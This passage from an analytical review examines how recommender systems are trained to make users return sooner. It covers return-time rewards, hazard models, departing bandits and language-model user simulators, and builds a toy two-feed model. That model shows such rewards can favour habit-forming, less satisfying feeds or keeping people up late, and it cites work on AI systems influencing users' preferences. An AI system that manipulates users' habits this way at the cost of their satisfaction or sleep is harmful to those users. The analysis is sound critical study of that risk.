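| GFN4Retention, first ranking stage | Fixed weights | Next-day retention +0.015% | +0.558% |
| GFN4Retention, second ranking stage | An existing reinforcement-learning method | Next-day retention +0.002%, not significant | +0.224% |
| Pinterest, saved and revisited Pins | Existing ranking | Active users +0.10% | +0.39% |
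| Pinterest, later actions in the same session | Existing ranking | Weekly active users +0.1% | +0.10% |

In four of the five comparisons, time spent rose more than retention, and for GFN4Retention it rose at least 37 times as much. GFN4Retention had a clearer effect on less active users, whose next-day retention rose by 0.069% in the first stage and 0.056% in the second. That makes sense, because users who already come every day can't raise next-day retention any further.

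### Peaks and endings

*Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* starts from the problem that a visit contains dozens of short videos, most of which are probably unrelated to the next visit. It uses a rule from psychology to pick out the moments a person is likely to remember, then trains a model to predict retention from them. Of the rules tested, the best was the peak–end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

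For Mei's Wednesday visit, the rule might select the best video about the singers' quarrel and the last one she saw. KuaiSim's return formula already gives special weight to the end of a session, and the peak–end rule also gives weight to the high point. In a long field experiment on Facebook Reels, the method significantly increased daily active users and the number of sessions. The paper estimates from public figures that the gain is worth about $555 million in annual revenue.

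*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites *Not All Impressions Are Created Equal* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) for the same approach. It models user return based on the peak–end rule and counts some videos more than others.

The rule describes how people remember an experience, so it is closer to satisfaction than a click count is. But the evidence from Reels is that it helps increase returns. A policy could exploit the rule by surrounding one excellent video with fifty dull ones and ending with a good one. Mei might remember that visit fondly and still, if asked, say it hadn't been worth 55 minutes.

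### Surveys and habits

Some companies survey their users. Chang and colleagues built a model for YouTube Shorts that treats survey answers, watch time, likes and dislikes as imperfect measurements of how much a person values a video, because the same watch time can reflect enjoyment or passive viewing. In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. They don't explain how YouTube calculates that measure or report any effect on whether users return.

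Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on a survey about people's true interests. Meta says the model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a survey measure for individual items because clicks and likes are poor guides to long-term satisfaction and retention. Both surveys provide information that a return-time reward lacks. A developer with survey answers could at least check whether a policy that shortens return times also improves what people say about the videos.

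None of these methods models habit. The peak–end rule covers people who return because they remember a good visit and expect another, but people can return out of habit whatever they expect. Pinterest's reward for unfamiliar interests may discourage repetition, but it doesn't measure whether people open the app out of habit.

Habit is most likely to matter with notifications, because they are cues to open the app. When Wang and colleagues added their rewards to the model that ranks Pinterest's notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. Some of the additional users may have seen something they wanted, and others may open the app whenever their phone buzzes. Those who respond to the buzz would keep coming for a while even if the notifications got worse. The test compared only two ways of ranking notifications, so it doesn't show how many users came for each reason.

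## How else can return and permanent churn be modelled?

In KuaiSim, each user has a patience counter and returns within ten days. Other models let the chance of return change during an absence, use logs to learn when users leave, or let dissatisfied users leave for good. Simulators built on language models also produce a reason for each exit. None of these models has separate terms for habit and satisfaction.

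### Hazards that change with time

Survival models drop the geometric model's assumption of a constant hazard. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the hazard at time $t$, now measured as a rate in continuous time. The probability that a user is still away at time $t$ is then

$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \lambda(x)\,dx}.$$

*A hazard based approach to user return time prediction* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to return times. The usual alternative was a Poisson model, which assumes a constant rate of visits. *A Price Driven Hazard Approach to User Retention* (2017) credits Kapoor and colleagues with showing that hazard models can predict returns better. One likely reason is that a hazard can follow daily routines, such as by rising every 24 hours for someone who reads the news at breakfast.

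A common way to include what a developer knows about a user is to multiply a shared hazard by a personal factor:

$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{w \cdot x}.$$

Here $x$ lists the user's features and $w$ lists their weights. If each like in the last session has a weight of 0.1, seven likes roughly double the hazard at every moment, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$.

Survival models can also learn from absences that haven't ended. Suppose the log had continued for three days after Mei's Wednesday visit and she hadn't come back. Her two completed gaps average 24.5 hours. Treating the 72-hour absence as a completed gap raises the average to 40.3 hours, which is still too low because she hasn't returned yet. If the hazard is constant, the standard estimate of the mean gap is all 121 hours of waiting divided by the two returns, or 60.5 hours.

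A hazard model can represent permanent churn if the return hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 1 per day and halves every day, its total over all time is about 1.44, and $e^{-1.44}$, or 24% of users, never return. Logs can't confirm that figure directly because they cover a limited period. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018) predicts returns within a fixed window and classes all other users as non-returning, including those who return the day after the window closes.

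A fitted hazard can have the same weakness as KuaiSim's personal bias, because likes can predict an early return without causing it.

*User Retention* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of this problem for the payment app Alipay. In the larger of its two data sets, people clicked 1.3% of the recommendations they saw but returned the day after seeing 55% of them, so most returns followed recommendations they hadn't clicked. The paper's model, UR-IPW, predicts next-day return separately after a click and after no click. It multiplies the item's features by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can approach 0 when a return depends only on the user. It also gives more weight to clicks from people who rarely click, so frequent clickers don't dominate the estimate.

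The objective, however, is the probability that a user clicks and then returns. Suppose Mei normally has a 90% chance of returning. An item she has a 20% chance of clicking scores 0.18 if it doesn't affect her return. Another item has a 10% chance of a click, but clicking it would make her certain to return. It scores 0.10, even though only this item would improve retention.

### DRN's activeness score

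Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DRN*, used survival analysis to design a reward for a news app. Each user has an activeness score, $A$, which decays between requests and jumps at every request:

$$A \leftarrow \min\left(1,\; A\,e^{-\lambda_0 \Delta t} + 0.32\right), \qquad r = r_{\text{click}} + 0.05\,A.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the last request, and $\lambda_0$ is $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ per second. Each user's score starts at 0.5, and Zheng and colleagues chose the jump so that one request a day returns the score to about 0.5. The table applies the formula to Mei's log, with her Wednesday requests six minutes apart.

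| Request | Time since the last one | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | | | 0.50 |
| Tuesday | 12 h 10 min | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, first | 36 h 48 min | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Wednesday, second | 6 min | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Wednesday, third | 6 min | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday, tenth | 6 min | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mei reaches the maximum activeness score twelve minutes into Wednesday's visit because the formula counts each request as a return. Someone who makes one request every day averages 0.31 over time. Someone who makes three in quick succession every second day averages 0.42, despite visiting half as often. A policy can therefore raise activeness by getting people to request another page, which they may do because they found nothing worth reading on the first.

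DRN's score grows with repeated use and fades without it, but does not affect when the user returns. DRN uses the same constant hazard of return for everyone, whatever their score and whatever they have read. This is too simple, because Zheng and colleagues observed in their own data that people usually come back at regular daily intervals.

In a month-long live test, adding activeness to the reward lowered the click rate from 1.11% to 0.89%. A version that also explored new recommendations more carefully reached 1.13%. Zheng and colleagues write that the activeness term makes users more active and that they will show this later in the paper, but the later results cover only the variety of news that people clicked, which did increase. So the paper gives no evidence that rewarding activeness brought anyone back sooner.

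### A simulator learned from logs

Zhao and colleagues present KuaiSim as an advance on earlier simulators, which they say ignored long-term feedback such as returns. FeedRec, which Zou and colleagues published four years earlier, is a counterexample. It contains a simulator called the S-network, which takes in a user's history and a recommended item and predicts the user's response, the time spent on the item, whether the user leaves and how long they stay away. If $z$ is the network's summary of the history and the item, the last two predictions are

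$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_l \cdot z + b_l)}}, \qquad v = w_v \cdot z + b_v,$$

where $v$ is the return time in days. Zou and colleagues trained the network on logs from an online shop, with more weight on sessions that resembled what the new policy would show. The policy then practised on a mixture of real and simulated sessions, and the network was updated as the policy changed.

Unlike KuaiSim's return formula, these equations don't assume that engagement brings people back. If long sessions precede long absences in the logs, the network can learn that pattern. The network may still treat a correlation as an effect of the recommendations.

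The return prediction is also crude because it is a single number instead of a range of possible return times, and nothing in the equation keeps it positive. The return-time part of FeedRec's reward is proportional to $1/v$, where $v$ is the predicted return time. This part is a hundred times larger for a prediction of 0.01 days than for a prediction of one day, and a slightly negative prediction turns it into a large penalty.

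The training data contain few returns. The 17-day log holds 633,345 sessions from 471,822 users, so at most about a quarter of the sessions are followed by another from the same user. A survival model could also learn from absences that had not ended when the log did, but the S-network can't, because its error formula requires a known return time.

FeedRec had the shortest estimated return time in an offline comparison, 3.9 days against 5.7 for the best competing method. But one weaker method's estimate was 18.3 days, longer than any gap in the log, so these figures are better for ranking the methods than for predicting how long people would stay away.

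Zhao and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad if it covers any simulator that predicts returns. KuaiSim does go further than FeedRec by simulating the user's next visit. FeedRec's simulated session stops when the user leaves, and the predicted return time affects only the reward.

### When a user may leave for good

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models permanent departure directly. It treats recommendation as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks from a few options and learns from the results. Here the options are categories of items, such as sport or economics. A user clicks on category $a$ with probability $P_a$ and then stays for another recommendation. If she doesn't click, she leaves forever with probability $\Lambda_a$. The reward is the number of clicks before she leaves.

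If all users have the same tastes, each recommendation loses the user with probability $\Lambda_a(1-P_a)$. A policy that always shows category $a$ therefore makes $1/(\Lambda_a(1-P_a))$ recommendations on average and collects

$$\frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)}$$

clicks. The best policy always shows the category with the highest value. Suppose people click on sport half the time and leave after half of the items they ignore. Sport earns $0.5/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 2$ clicks per user. If they click on economics only 40% of the time but leave after a fifth of the items they ignore, it earns $0.4/(0.2 \times 0.6) = 3.3$. A myopic policy would choose sport because it has the higher click rate.

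The problem becomes harder when users differ in ways the recommender can't observe. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, each user leaves after the first item they don't click. The table gives the click probabilities.

| | Type x, 40% of users | Type y, 60% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The best policy shows category 2 for the first six recommendations and then category 1 until the user leaves. Type-x users click on category 2 slightly more often than type-y users do, so each click makes it a little more likely that the user is type x. After six clicks, that probability has risen from 40% to about 44%. Category 2 is still more likely to get the next click (39.4% against 37.6%), but category 1 keeps type-x users much longer, and this now outweighs the lower chance of an immediate click. The gain over always showing category 2 is less than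 two clicks per 100,000 users, because so few users stay for a seventh recommendation.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that with two user types, two categories and certain departure after a missed click, the best policy either shows one category throughout or switches once. Because there are so few policies to compare, a recommender that starts without knowing the probabilities can learn them from successive users, and its average loss per user shrinks towards zero.

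Permanent loss doesn't always call for a different policy from delayed return. Suppose users with the same tastes come back after each departure, and the delay leaves a fraction $\delta$ of the value of their future clicks. If clicks within a visit aren't discounted, the total value of always showing category $a$ is

$$V_a = \frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)(1-\delta)}.$$

Users leave permanently when $\delta = 0$. Any other $\delta$ multiplies the value of every category by the same factor, so economics still has a higher value than sport.

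Whether users can return matters when the recommender has to learn what they like, because it can use what it learns from a missed click only if the user comes back. Suppose 60% of users click on sport with probability 0.6 and on economics with probability 0.2, while the other 40% have the opposite tastes. If everyone leaves permanently after one missed click, the best policy shows only sport, since each click makes it more likely that the user prefers sport and a missed click leaves no chance to switch. If the user instead came back the next day, the missed click would lower the probability that she prefers sport from 60% to 43%, and the recommender could offer economics.

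Because clicks are a positive reward, a policy gains nothing by driving users away. It could gain from doing so under a retention method that stopped adding return-time penalties after a departure. But in this model a user who clicks always stays, so Mei's Wednesday visit would carry no risk of departure until she skipped something, however much she regretted the evening. Ben-Porat and colleagues say the reward could equally represent the user's utility if utility means the number of clicks or articles read, but that definition equates engagement with satisfaction. The model also doesn't track the time between visits, so it can't represent a user who stays away for a week and then returns.

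### Exit decisions from language models

Language-model simulators replace the exit formula with a written prompt. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Agent4Rec, in which 1,000 simulated users browse films four at a time. Each user has a description of its tastes and an activity trait based on how many films a real user had rated. After each page, the language model describes the user's satisfaction and fatigue, then combines them with the activity trait to decide whether to exit. The simulator forces an exit after five pages. After the user exits, the simulator prompts it for a score from 1 to 10 and an explanation.

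The quality of the recommendations barely affected when users left. They left after 2.99 pages on average when shown random films and after 3.02 when shown films from LightGCN, one of the stronger recommenders, even though they watched only 31% of the random films and 50% of LightGCN's.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the activity trait was responsible. The researchers took low-activity users and changed only that trait to high. They also varied the share of films that a recommender had ranked as suitable for the user. The table gives results for Agent4Rec and SimUSER, a similar simulator, on film data.

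| Simulator and activity | Pages seen, half suitable | Pages seen, a tenth suitable | Simulated satisfaction, half suitable | Simulated satisfaction, a tenth suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec, high | 3.10 | 3.89 | 7.44 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, low | 4.44 | 2.02 | 4.85 | 3.89 |
| SimUSER, high | 4.97 | 4.99 | 7.12 | 6.03 |

Low-activity users in Agent4Rec leave after one page whether the films suit them or not. Making them highly active more than doubles their simulated satisfaction, even when nine films in ten are unsuitable. In SimUSER, low-activity users leave sooner when the films are worse, but high-activity users see almost every page either way. A developer who tested a recommender on a more active set of simulated users could mistake the effect of their activity for better recommendations.

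Kim and colleagues compare this with real ratings, where more active people give lower ratings on average. That is good evidence against the inflated satisfaction scores but weaker evidence about exits, because someone can rate films strictly and still keep browsing poor pages out of habit.

Their remedy, PQA, compares each page with the categories the user has usually chosen and labels it above, near or below that standard. The model is prompted to judge quality before considering activity, and two poor pages in a row force an exit. This makes part of the decision a fixed rule again, somewhat like KuaiSim's temper. Recommenders trained on the resulting data generally made slightly better predictions, so the data are useful, but this doesn't show that people leave after two poor pages.

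Another simulator, in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), has a language model infer fatigue, curiosity and boredom before choosing an action such as exit. The simulator then stores a short rationale for the choice. *Autonomous Information Seeking* describes such exit actions as showing how satisfaction and fatigue affect the decision to continue. But a language model can write a plausible account of boredom even if boredom doesn't make real people leave, and the rationale comes from the same model as the decision.

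Checking the reasons simulated users give for leaving would require real people to explain their own exits. The Agent4Rec paper compares simulated tastes and ratings with real ones, but for the explanations it gives only one sample interview with a simulated user. *Beyond Action Imitation* notes that existing language-model simulators learn mainly from records of what people did, not why they did it. Such records can be used to check the timing of a simulated exit but not the stated reason for it.

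Agent4Rec also doesn't model the decision to return. In one experiment, its users go through four rounds of recommendations, but the experimenters start each round, so even a user who left dissatisfied comes back.

### The models side by side

The table covers the user models described so far, plus one row for the methods that train on return times without modelling the user. DRN's activeness is the only state that rises with every request, whatever the user sees, and it doesn't affect when the user returns.

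| Model | Session end | Return time | Churn | State that grows with repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecSim, SlateQ environment | Time budget runs out; good documents slow this | None | None | Interest in topics the user already likes |
| RecSim, chocolate and kale | Fixed number of clicks | None | None | None from use alone; satisfaction depends on the mix |
| RecSim NG, satisfaction model | Fixed number of steps | None | User may stop choosing, but can be won back | None from use alone; satisfaction follows the trend in quality |
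| Time-constrained shopping | Time budget runs out; nothing extends it | None | None | None |
| KuaiSim | Temper runs out | Day 1 to 10, sooner after an engaging last list | None | Possibly the personal bias, through the user's history |
| RLUR, AURO, GFN4Retention | From logs or a simulator | Observed and used as a reward | None | None of their own |
| Hazard models | Not modelled | Follows a hazard that can vary with time and user | Possible if the total hazard is finite | Only if past visits are among the features |
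| UR-IPW | Not modelled | Next-day return, yes or no | None | None of its own |
| DRN | Not modelled | Constant hazard, the same for everyone | None | Activeness, which decays between requests |
| FeedRec | Predicted by a network | One predicted number; no second visit | Not separate from leaving | Possibly, through the user's history |
| Departing bandits | Only when the user leaves for good | None | Possible after any item the user doesn't click | None |
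| Agent4Rec | Language model decides; five pages at most | None | None | Remembered fatigue and satisfaction, with no fixed rule |

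## When does a reward for early return favour habit over satisfaction?

A return-time reward favours habit when prompting people to come back is easier than giving them a visit they value, and the policy's planning horizon is long enough to capture the benefit. A user's next visit depends on their satisfaction with the last one, the strength of their habit, and outside circumstances such as a day off or a flight. The reward depends only on the time between visits, so a policy trained on it will shorten that time in whichever way is easiest.

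Researchers disagree about how much a user's return indicates about their satisfaction. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* treats the retention signal as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of a session. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier work in which people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. If people return for several reasons, a developer needs to know when a policy gains more reward from one reason than from another, and a small invented model can show this.

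### Two feeds

All the numbers in this model are illustrative. Let $S$ be the user's satisfaction with a visit and $H$ the strength of her habit, both between 0 and 1. Her chance of returning on any given day is

$$p = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4H.$$

The 0.2 stands for outside circumstances, so even a dissatisfied user with no habit has one chance in five of returning each day. Because $p$ stays the same throughout an absence, her mean return time is $1/p$ days. After every visit, her habit changes:

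$$H \leftarrow 0.8H + 0.2c.$$

Here $c$ is how strongly the feed prompts the next visit. A feed could raise $c$ by stopping a serial just before its climax, or by drawing her into arguments whose replies arrive as notifications. Each visit moves $H$ a fifth of the way towards $c$.

The habit equation has the same form as one in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's model, a habit grows each time someone repeats a response, whatever the outcome, and it grows more slowly as it nears its maximum. The habit equation here also leaves out satisfaction, an assumption tested below.

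Feed A offers videos that people are glad to have seen but does little to prompt the next visit ($S = 0.8$, $c = 0.2$). Feed B is half as satisfying but strongly prompts the next visit ($S = 0.4$, $c = 0.9$). Each feed starts with a user who has no habit.

| Return | Daily chance, feed A | Daily chance, feed B | Mean gap, feed A (days) | Mean gap, feed B (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2.27 | 3.13 |
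| Second | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2.19 | 2.55 |
| Third | 0.47 | 0.45 | 2.13 | 2.22 |
| Fourth | 0.48 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 2.02 |
| Tenth | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| In the long run | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 1.47 |

Feed B brings users back later at first, but sooner from the fourth return onwards, so a policy's choice of feed depends on its discount factor. The next table shows the sum of all future gaps, with each gap multiplied by the discount factor once for every earlier return, as in RLUR.

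| Discount factor | Total for feed A (days) | Total for feed B (days) | Feed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.27 | 3.13 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.42 | 5.43 | A |
| 0.9 | 20.41 | 19.22 | B |
| 0.95 | 39.83 | 34.50 | B |

The better choice switches from A to B when the discount factor rises above about 0.85. A policy that can change between visits could build the habit with B and then switch to A, but at 0.9 and 0.95, showing B at every visit is still best. Once the habit is fully formed, showing A for one visit brings the user back 0.22 days sooner, but it also weakens the habit, which at 0.9 adds 0.41 discounted days to later gaps.

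Feed B wins in the long run because its stronger prompting adds $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ to the return probability, while its lower satisfaction subtracts only $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. If the weight on habit were below about 0.17 instead of 0.4, A would win at every discount factor. Lower satisfaction does not itself increase the reward, so the policy sacrifices satisfaction only when the available videos force a choice between satisfaction and prompting. A third feed with $S = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$ would have a return probability of 0.8, and the policy would choose it over both A and B.

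### How far ahead the policy looks

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can change the people whose responses they are trained on. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop differently than they would if the system took no action. The definition concerns changes in how people evaluate what the system does, but the same comparison works for habit. With feed A as the baseline, the return-time objective creates an incentive to change habits at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.5.

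An example from Carroll and colleagues has the same structure as the two feeds. A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracies. He hates the first one, which earns the system −100, but once he is converted, each further one earns +100. Converting him increases the total reward only from the third step onwards, so a system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no reason to start. For a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system will bring about the change if doing so increases the long-run average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. A habit can fade, so the proof doesn't cover the two feeds, but when the discount factor is close to 1, the long-run averages of 1.47 and 1.92 days still determine which feed the system chooses.

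Shortening a policy's horizon doesn't always prevent harmful influence, because some influence is rewarded immediately and does its harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but erodes the user's trust. Only a policy with a longer horizon accounts for that loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A developer who lowered the discount factor to stop a policy from choosing feed B could therefore end up with clickbait instead of feed A.

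How far ahead a policy must look before it chooses feed B depends on how fast habits form. In the two-feed model, $H$ moves 20% of the way towards $c$ at each visit. Zhang and colleagues used 4% in their simulations of lever-pressing and reversal learning, and they note that earlier work used values as low as 0.1%. At 4%, feed B doesn't overtake A until the fifteenth return, and a policy with a discount factor of 0.95 chooses A. The policy switches to B when the discount factor is just above 0.96. Nobody has measured the corresponding rate for the retention methods described here, so RLUR's discount factor of 0.95 could be above or below the switching point.

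Even when a low discount factor makes training short-sighted, long-run results can still influence which policy a developer chooses. Cai and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it outperformed the other values in their system. A developer who did the same with the two feeds, and judged each trained policy by its return times after months of use, would reject the policies trained at 0 and 0.5 because they settle at 1.92 days. Carroll and colleagues give a related warning that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

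The length of a test matters for the same reason. Suppose a developer switches people to feed A after they have used feed B for months. They keep their habit for a while and enjoy the videos more, so their return probability rises from 0.68 to 0.80. By the fourth return it has dropped to 0.66, and it keeps falling towards 0.52. A test of only the first few visits would favour feed A, the more satisfying feed, while a longer test would favour feed B.

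### Turning occasional visitors into regular ones

As in the earlier example of fast and slow returners, a policy that minimizes average return time gains most from making irregular visitors more regular. Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.25 shortens the average return time by a day, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 shortens it by about 84 minutes.

By itself, this doesn't favour habit. For any one user, a rise of 0.05 in return probability shortens the mean gap by the same amount whether it comes from better videos or stronger prompts. But irregular visitors include people who open the app only when they need something, some of whom are already as satisfied as they can be. If all of Mei's visits were like the one about the dripping tap, with $S = 1$ and $H = 0$, her return probability would be 0.5, and better videos couldn't raise it. A habit of 0.5 would raise it to 0.7 and cut her mean gap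 from 2 days to 1.43. These extra visits would increase the reward even though she didn't need them.

Habits are also harder to build in people who come rarely, which weakens this incentive. The two-feed model changes $H$ only when the user visits, but habits also fade between visits. Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, include this decay in an equation tested on toothbrushing. Habit strength falls by a fixed fraction at every time step and grows when the person performs the behaviour in the presence of the cue. Suppose it falls by 5% a day and each cued visit restores 20% of what is missing. Someone who visits every day then reaches an average strength of 0.8, compared with 0.44 for someone who visits one day in five and 0.17 for someone who visits one day in twenty. A policy therefore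 has the least power to form habits in the least regular visitors, even though it can save the most time with them.

### Keeping people up late

A policy can also shorten return times without bringing anyone back sooner, because return time is measured from the last request of a session. If a user opens the app at 8:00 every morning, whatever happened the night before, her return time is 10 hours when she stops watching at 22:00 and 8 hours when the feed keeps her watching until midnight. Stopping at 22:00 and coming back at 6:00 would also give a return time of 8 hours, but the user who watched until midnight came back no earlier than usual and lost up to two hours of sleep.

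Measuring from the start of one visit to the start of the next would remove this incentive. In the example, if both evening visits began at 21:00, the interval would be 11 hours either way. But time in the app would then count as part of the wait, so a policy could lower its penalty by ending long visits early. Counting the days on which a user opens the app avoids both problems but gives no credit for a second visit on the same day.

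### Which of these routes exist in KuaiSim?

KuaiSim has no variable for satisfaction or habit. Its return probability depends on engagement with the last list, a global constant and a personal bias, so feeds A and B would differ only in the responses they attract. If B's cliffhangers and quarrels drew more likes and comments at the end of a visit, a policy trained in KuaiSim would choose B even with a discount factor of 0, and no habit would be involved. If A drew more, the reward would not directly favour B, however strongly B prompted real people to return.

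Something like habit could still arise through the personal bias, since a few quick returns in a user's history may raise the probability of more, much as $H$ does in the two-feed model. A policy could start this loop with engaging final lists but not with prompts, because the simulated user responds to prompts only through her feedback on the videos.

In KuaiSim, too, return times can be shortened more for irregular visitors, though the ten-day limit reduces the difference. Without the limit, a user with a daily return probability of 0.05 would stay away for 20 days on average. If the simulator records every longer gap as ten days, her mean return time is about 8 days, and doubling her return probability shortens it by 1.5 days instead of 10. Keeping a user watching later at night doesn't shorten her return time, because Zhao and colleagues count return times in whole days. The user who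 returns at 8:00 has a return time of one day whether she stopped watching at 22:00 or just before midnight.

### What RLUR closes and leaves open

RLUR's policy can't send notifications or edit a serial, but it can partly control how strongly the feed prompts the next visit through its eight ranking weights. These apply to predictions of watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to a creator's personal page. If the app notifies people about replies to their comments and new videos from creators they follow, higher weights on comments and follows will lead to more notifications later. Training can favour these higher weights if they tend to precede shorter gaps between visits, even if the policy has no concept of habit.

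Dividing each return time by a prediction could remove most of the gain from habit. Suppose that feeds A and B have reached their long-run return probabilities and that the classifier predicts them correctly. With a 24-hour threshold and a constant hazard, the average normalized score is 1.85 for A and 1.82 for B. B's mean return time is 24% shorter than A's in the two-feed model, but its score is only 1.5% lower, because the classifier already predicts quick returns for people with a strong habit. This works only if the classifier's inputs contain information about the habit. The division also removes the credit for predictable returns that come from satisfaction, so it reduces the reward for habit without increasing the relative reward for satisfaction.

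Whether it also stops the policy from keeping people up late depends on whether the classifier knows when the session ended. Cai and colleagues set the threshold at the 60th percentile of return times. Suppose, for illustration, that this is nine hours and that a user always returns at 8:00.

| Classifier | Score if she stops at 22:00 | Score if she stops at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the time; predicts a 50% chance of return within nine hours | 2.22 | 1.78 |
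| Knows the time; predicts 10% at 22:00 and 90% at midnight | 1.23 | 3.00 (the limit) |

Lower scores are better, so the first classifier rewards the policy for keeping her until midnight. The second penalizes it heavily because it predicts a return within nine hours after a midnight finish, and an eight-hour gap is long by that standard. Cai and colleagues don't list the classifier's inputs, so either case is possible.

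The immediate reward makes the late-night incentive worse because it includes watch time in seconds. Two more hours of viewing add 7,200 to that reward. The return-time score never exceeds 3, so its discounted total can't exceed 60 with a discount factor of 0.95. Cai and colleagues give both critics a weight of 1.0. Without rescaling, one extra minute of watching would therefore count as much as the largest possible improvement in all future return times. They don't mention rescaling, but a working system would probably need it, because otherwise RLUR would in effect be a method for increasing watch time.

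The immediate reward, watch time, favours whichever feed people watch for longer. If that is A, because its videos are better, watch time counteracts the early-return reward, which favours the habit-forming feed B. If people watch B for longer because of its cliffhangers, both rewards favour B. Separate policies for high-activity and low-activity users don't affect the choice between A and B, though they do prevent one group's gains from being traded directly against the other's.

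### When the argument fails

The case for feed B assumes that a habit can grow without satisfaction. If habit instead grows only from satisfaction, so that $c = S$ for each feed, feed A's return probability rises from 0.44 to 0.76 and feed B's from 0.32 to 0.48. In the long run, users return to A after 1.32 days on average and to B after 2.08. Feed A is better at every return, so a policy chooses it at every discount factor. A return-time reward then favours the feed that people find more satisfying.

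Psychologists have two relevant accounts of habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a model-free account, in which people learn the long-run value of an action from the rewards and punishments it has brought in a given context. An app habit would then have to develop from visits that were rewarding in some way, though a brief thrill might be enough. In the other account, repetition alone strengthens a habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports modelling evidence for this, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a tendency to repeat actions that doesn't depend directly on past rewards.

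*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested the two accounts with new tasks. One varied how often people made a choice separately from how much reward it brought, and another offered no external reward. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits in the later test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures. But none of the laboratory measures was associated with the habits people reported in real life, so the results are weak evidence about why people open an app.

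Even if repetition is enough, feed B must still prompt visits in some way that A doesn't. If every visit strengthened the habit equally, $c$ would be the same for both feeds. With $c = 0.5$, for example, A would settle at 0.64 and B at 0.52, and A would be better throughout. So the argument also fails if the policy can't influence $c$.

Some systems may be able to foster habits. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which proposes scheduled breaks to sustain engagement, warns that someone could use such schedules to foster addictive habits by varying rewards over time. Notifications are a more familiar tool, but their effect on habit is less clear. *Beyond physical isolation* lists their sounds among the cues for habitual checking, alongside silence and boredom. But Zhang and colleagues note in their toothbrushing paper that reminders in habit-building apps produce repetition but can hinder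 a real habit, which would attach to a cue in the person's surroundings. If Mei had learned to open the app at the bus stop, she would carry on after the notifications stopped, which she wouldn't do if she opened it only when her phone buzzed.

A policy trained on return time would benefit from choosing feed B whether $c$ acted through habit or directly on the return probability. If $c$ took the place of $H$, there would be no habit to build up first, and the return probability would start at 0.68 for feed B and 0.52 for feed A. A policy with a discount factor of 0 would then choose B as well. The user would still come back more often to a feed she values less, though no longer out of habit in the strict sense.

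Permanent churn can also reverse the example's result, but only if the objective counts the people who leave. Suppose 1% of feed A's users quit for good after each visit, compared with 3% of feed B's users, who are less satisfied. After 20 visits, A has lost 18% of its users and B has lost 46%. The table shows the totals at a discount factor of 0.95 for three ways of handling departures.

| Treatment of departed users | Total for feed A (days) | Total for feed B (days) | Feed chosen |
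|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody departs | 39.8 | 34.5 | B |
| The sum ends when a user departs | 33.3 | 22.8 | B |
| Each later visit a departed user would have made counts as a ten-day gap | 66.9 | 99.2 | A |

In the second row, churn increases feed B's lead, because a user who has left adds no more waiting time. Only the reward in the third row favours keeping people satisfied enough to stay. The ten-day penalty for losing a user is arbitrary, and a small enough penalty would leave B ahead. A developer who relies on churn to discourage feed B therefore has to decide how large that penalty should be.

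### An incentive is not evidence of behaviour

The two-feed model shows that a reward for early return can create an incentive to build habits at the expense of satisfaction, but it is not evidence that RLUR or any other deployed system has done so. Even with the incentive, a policy has to learn the strategy, and it may lack the information to do so.

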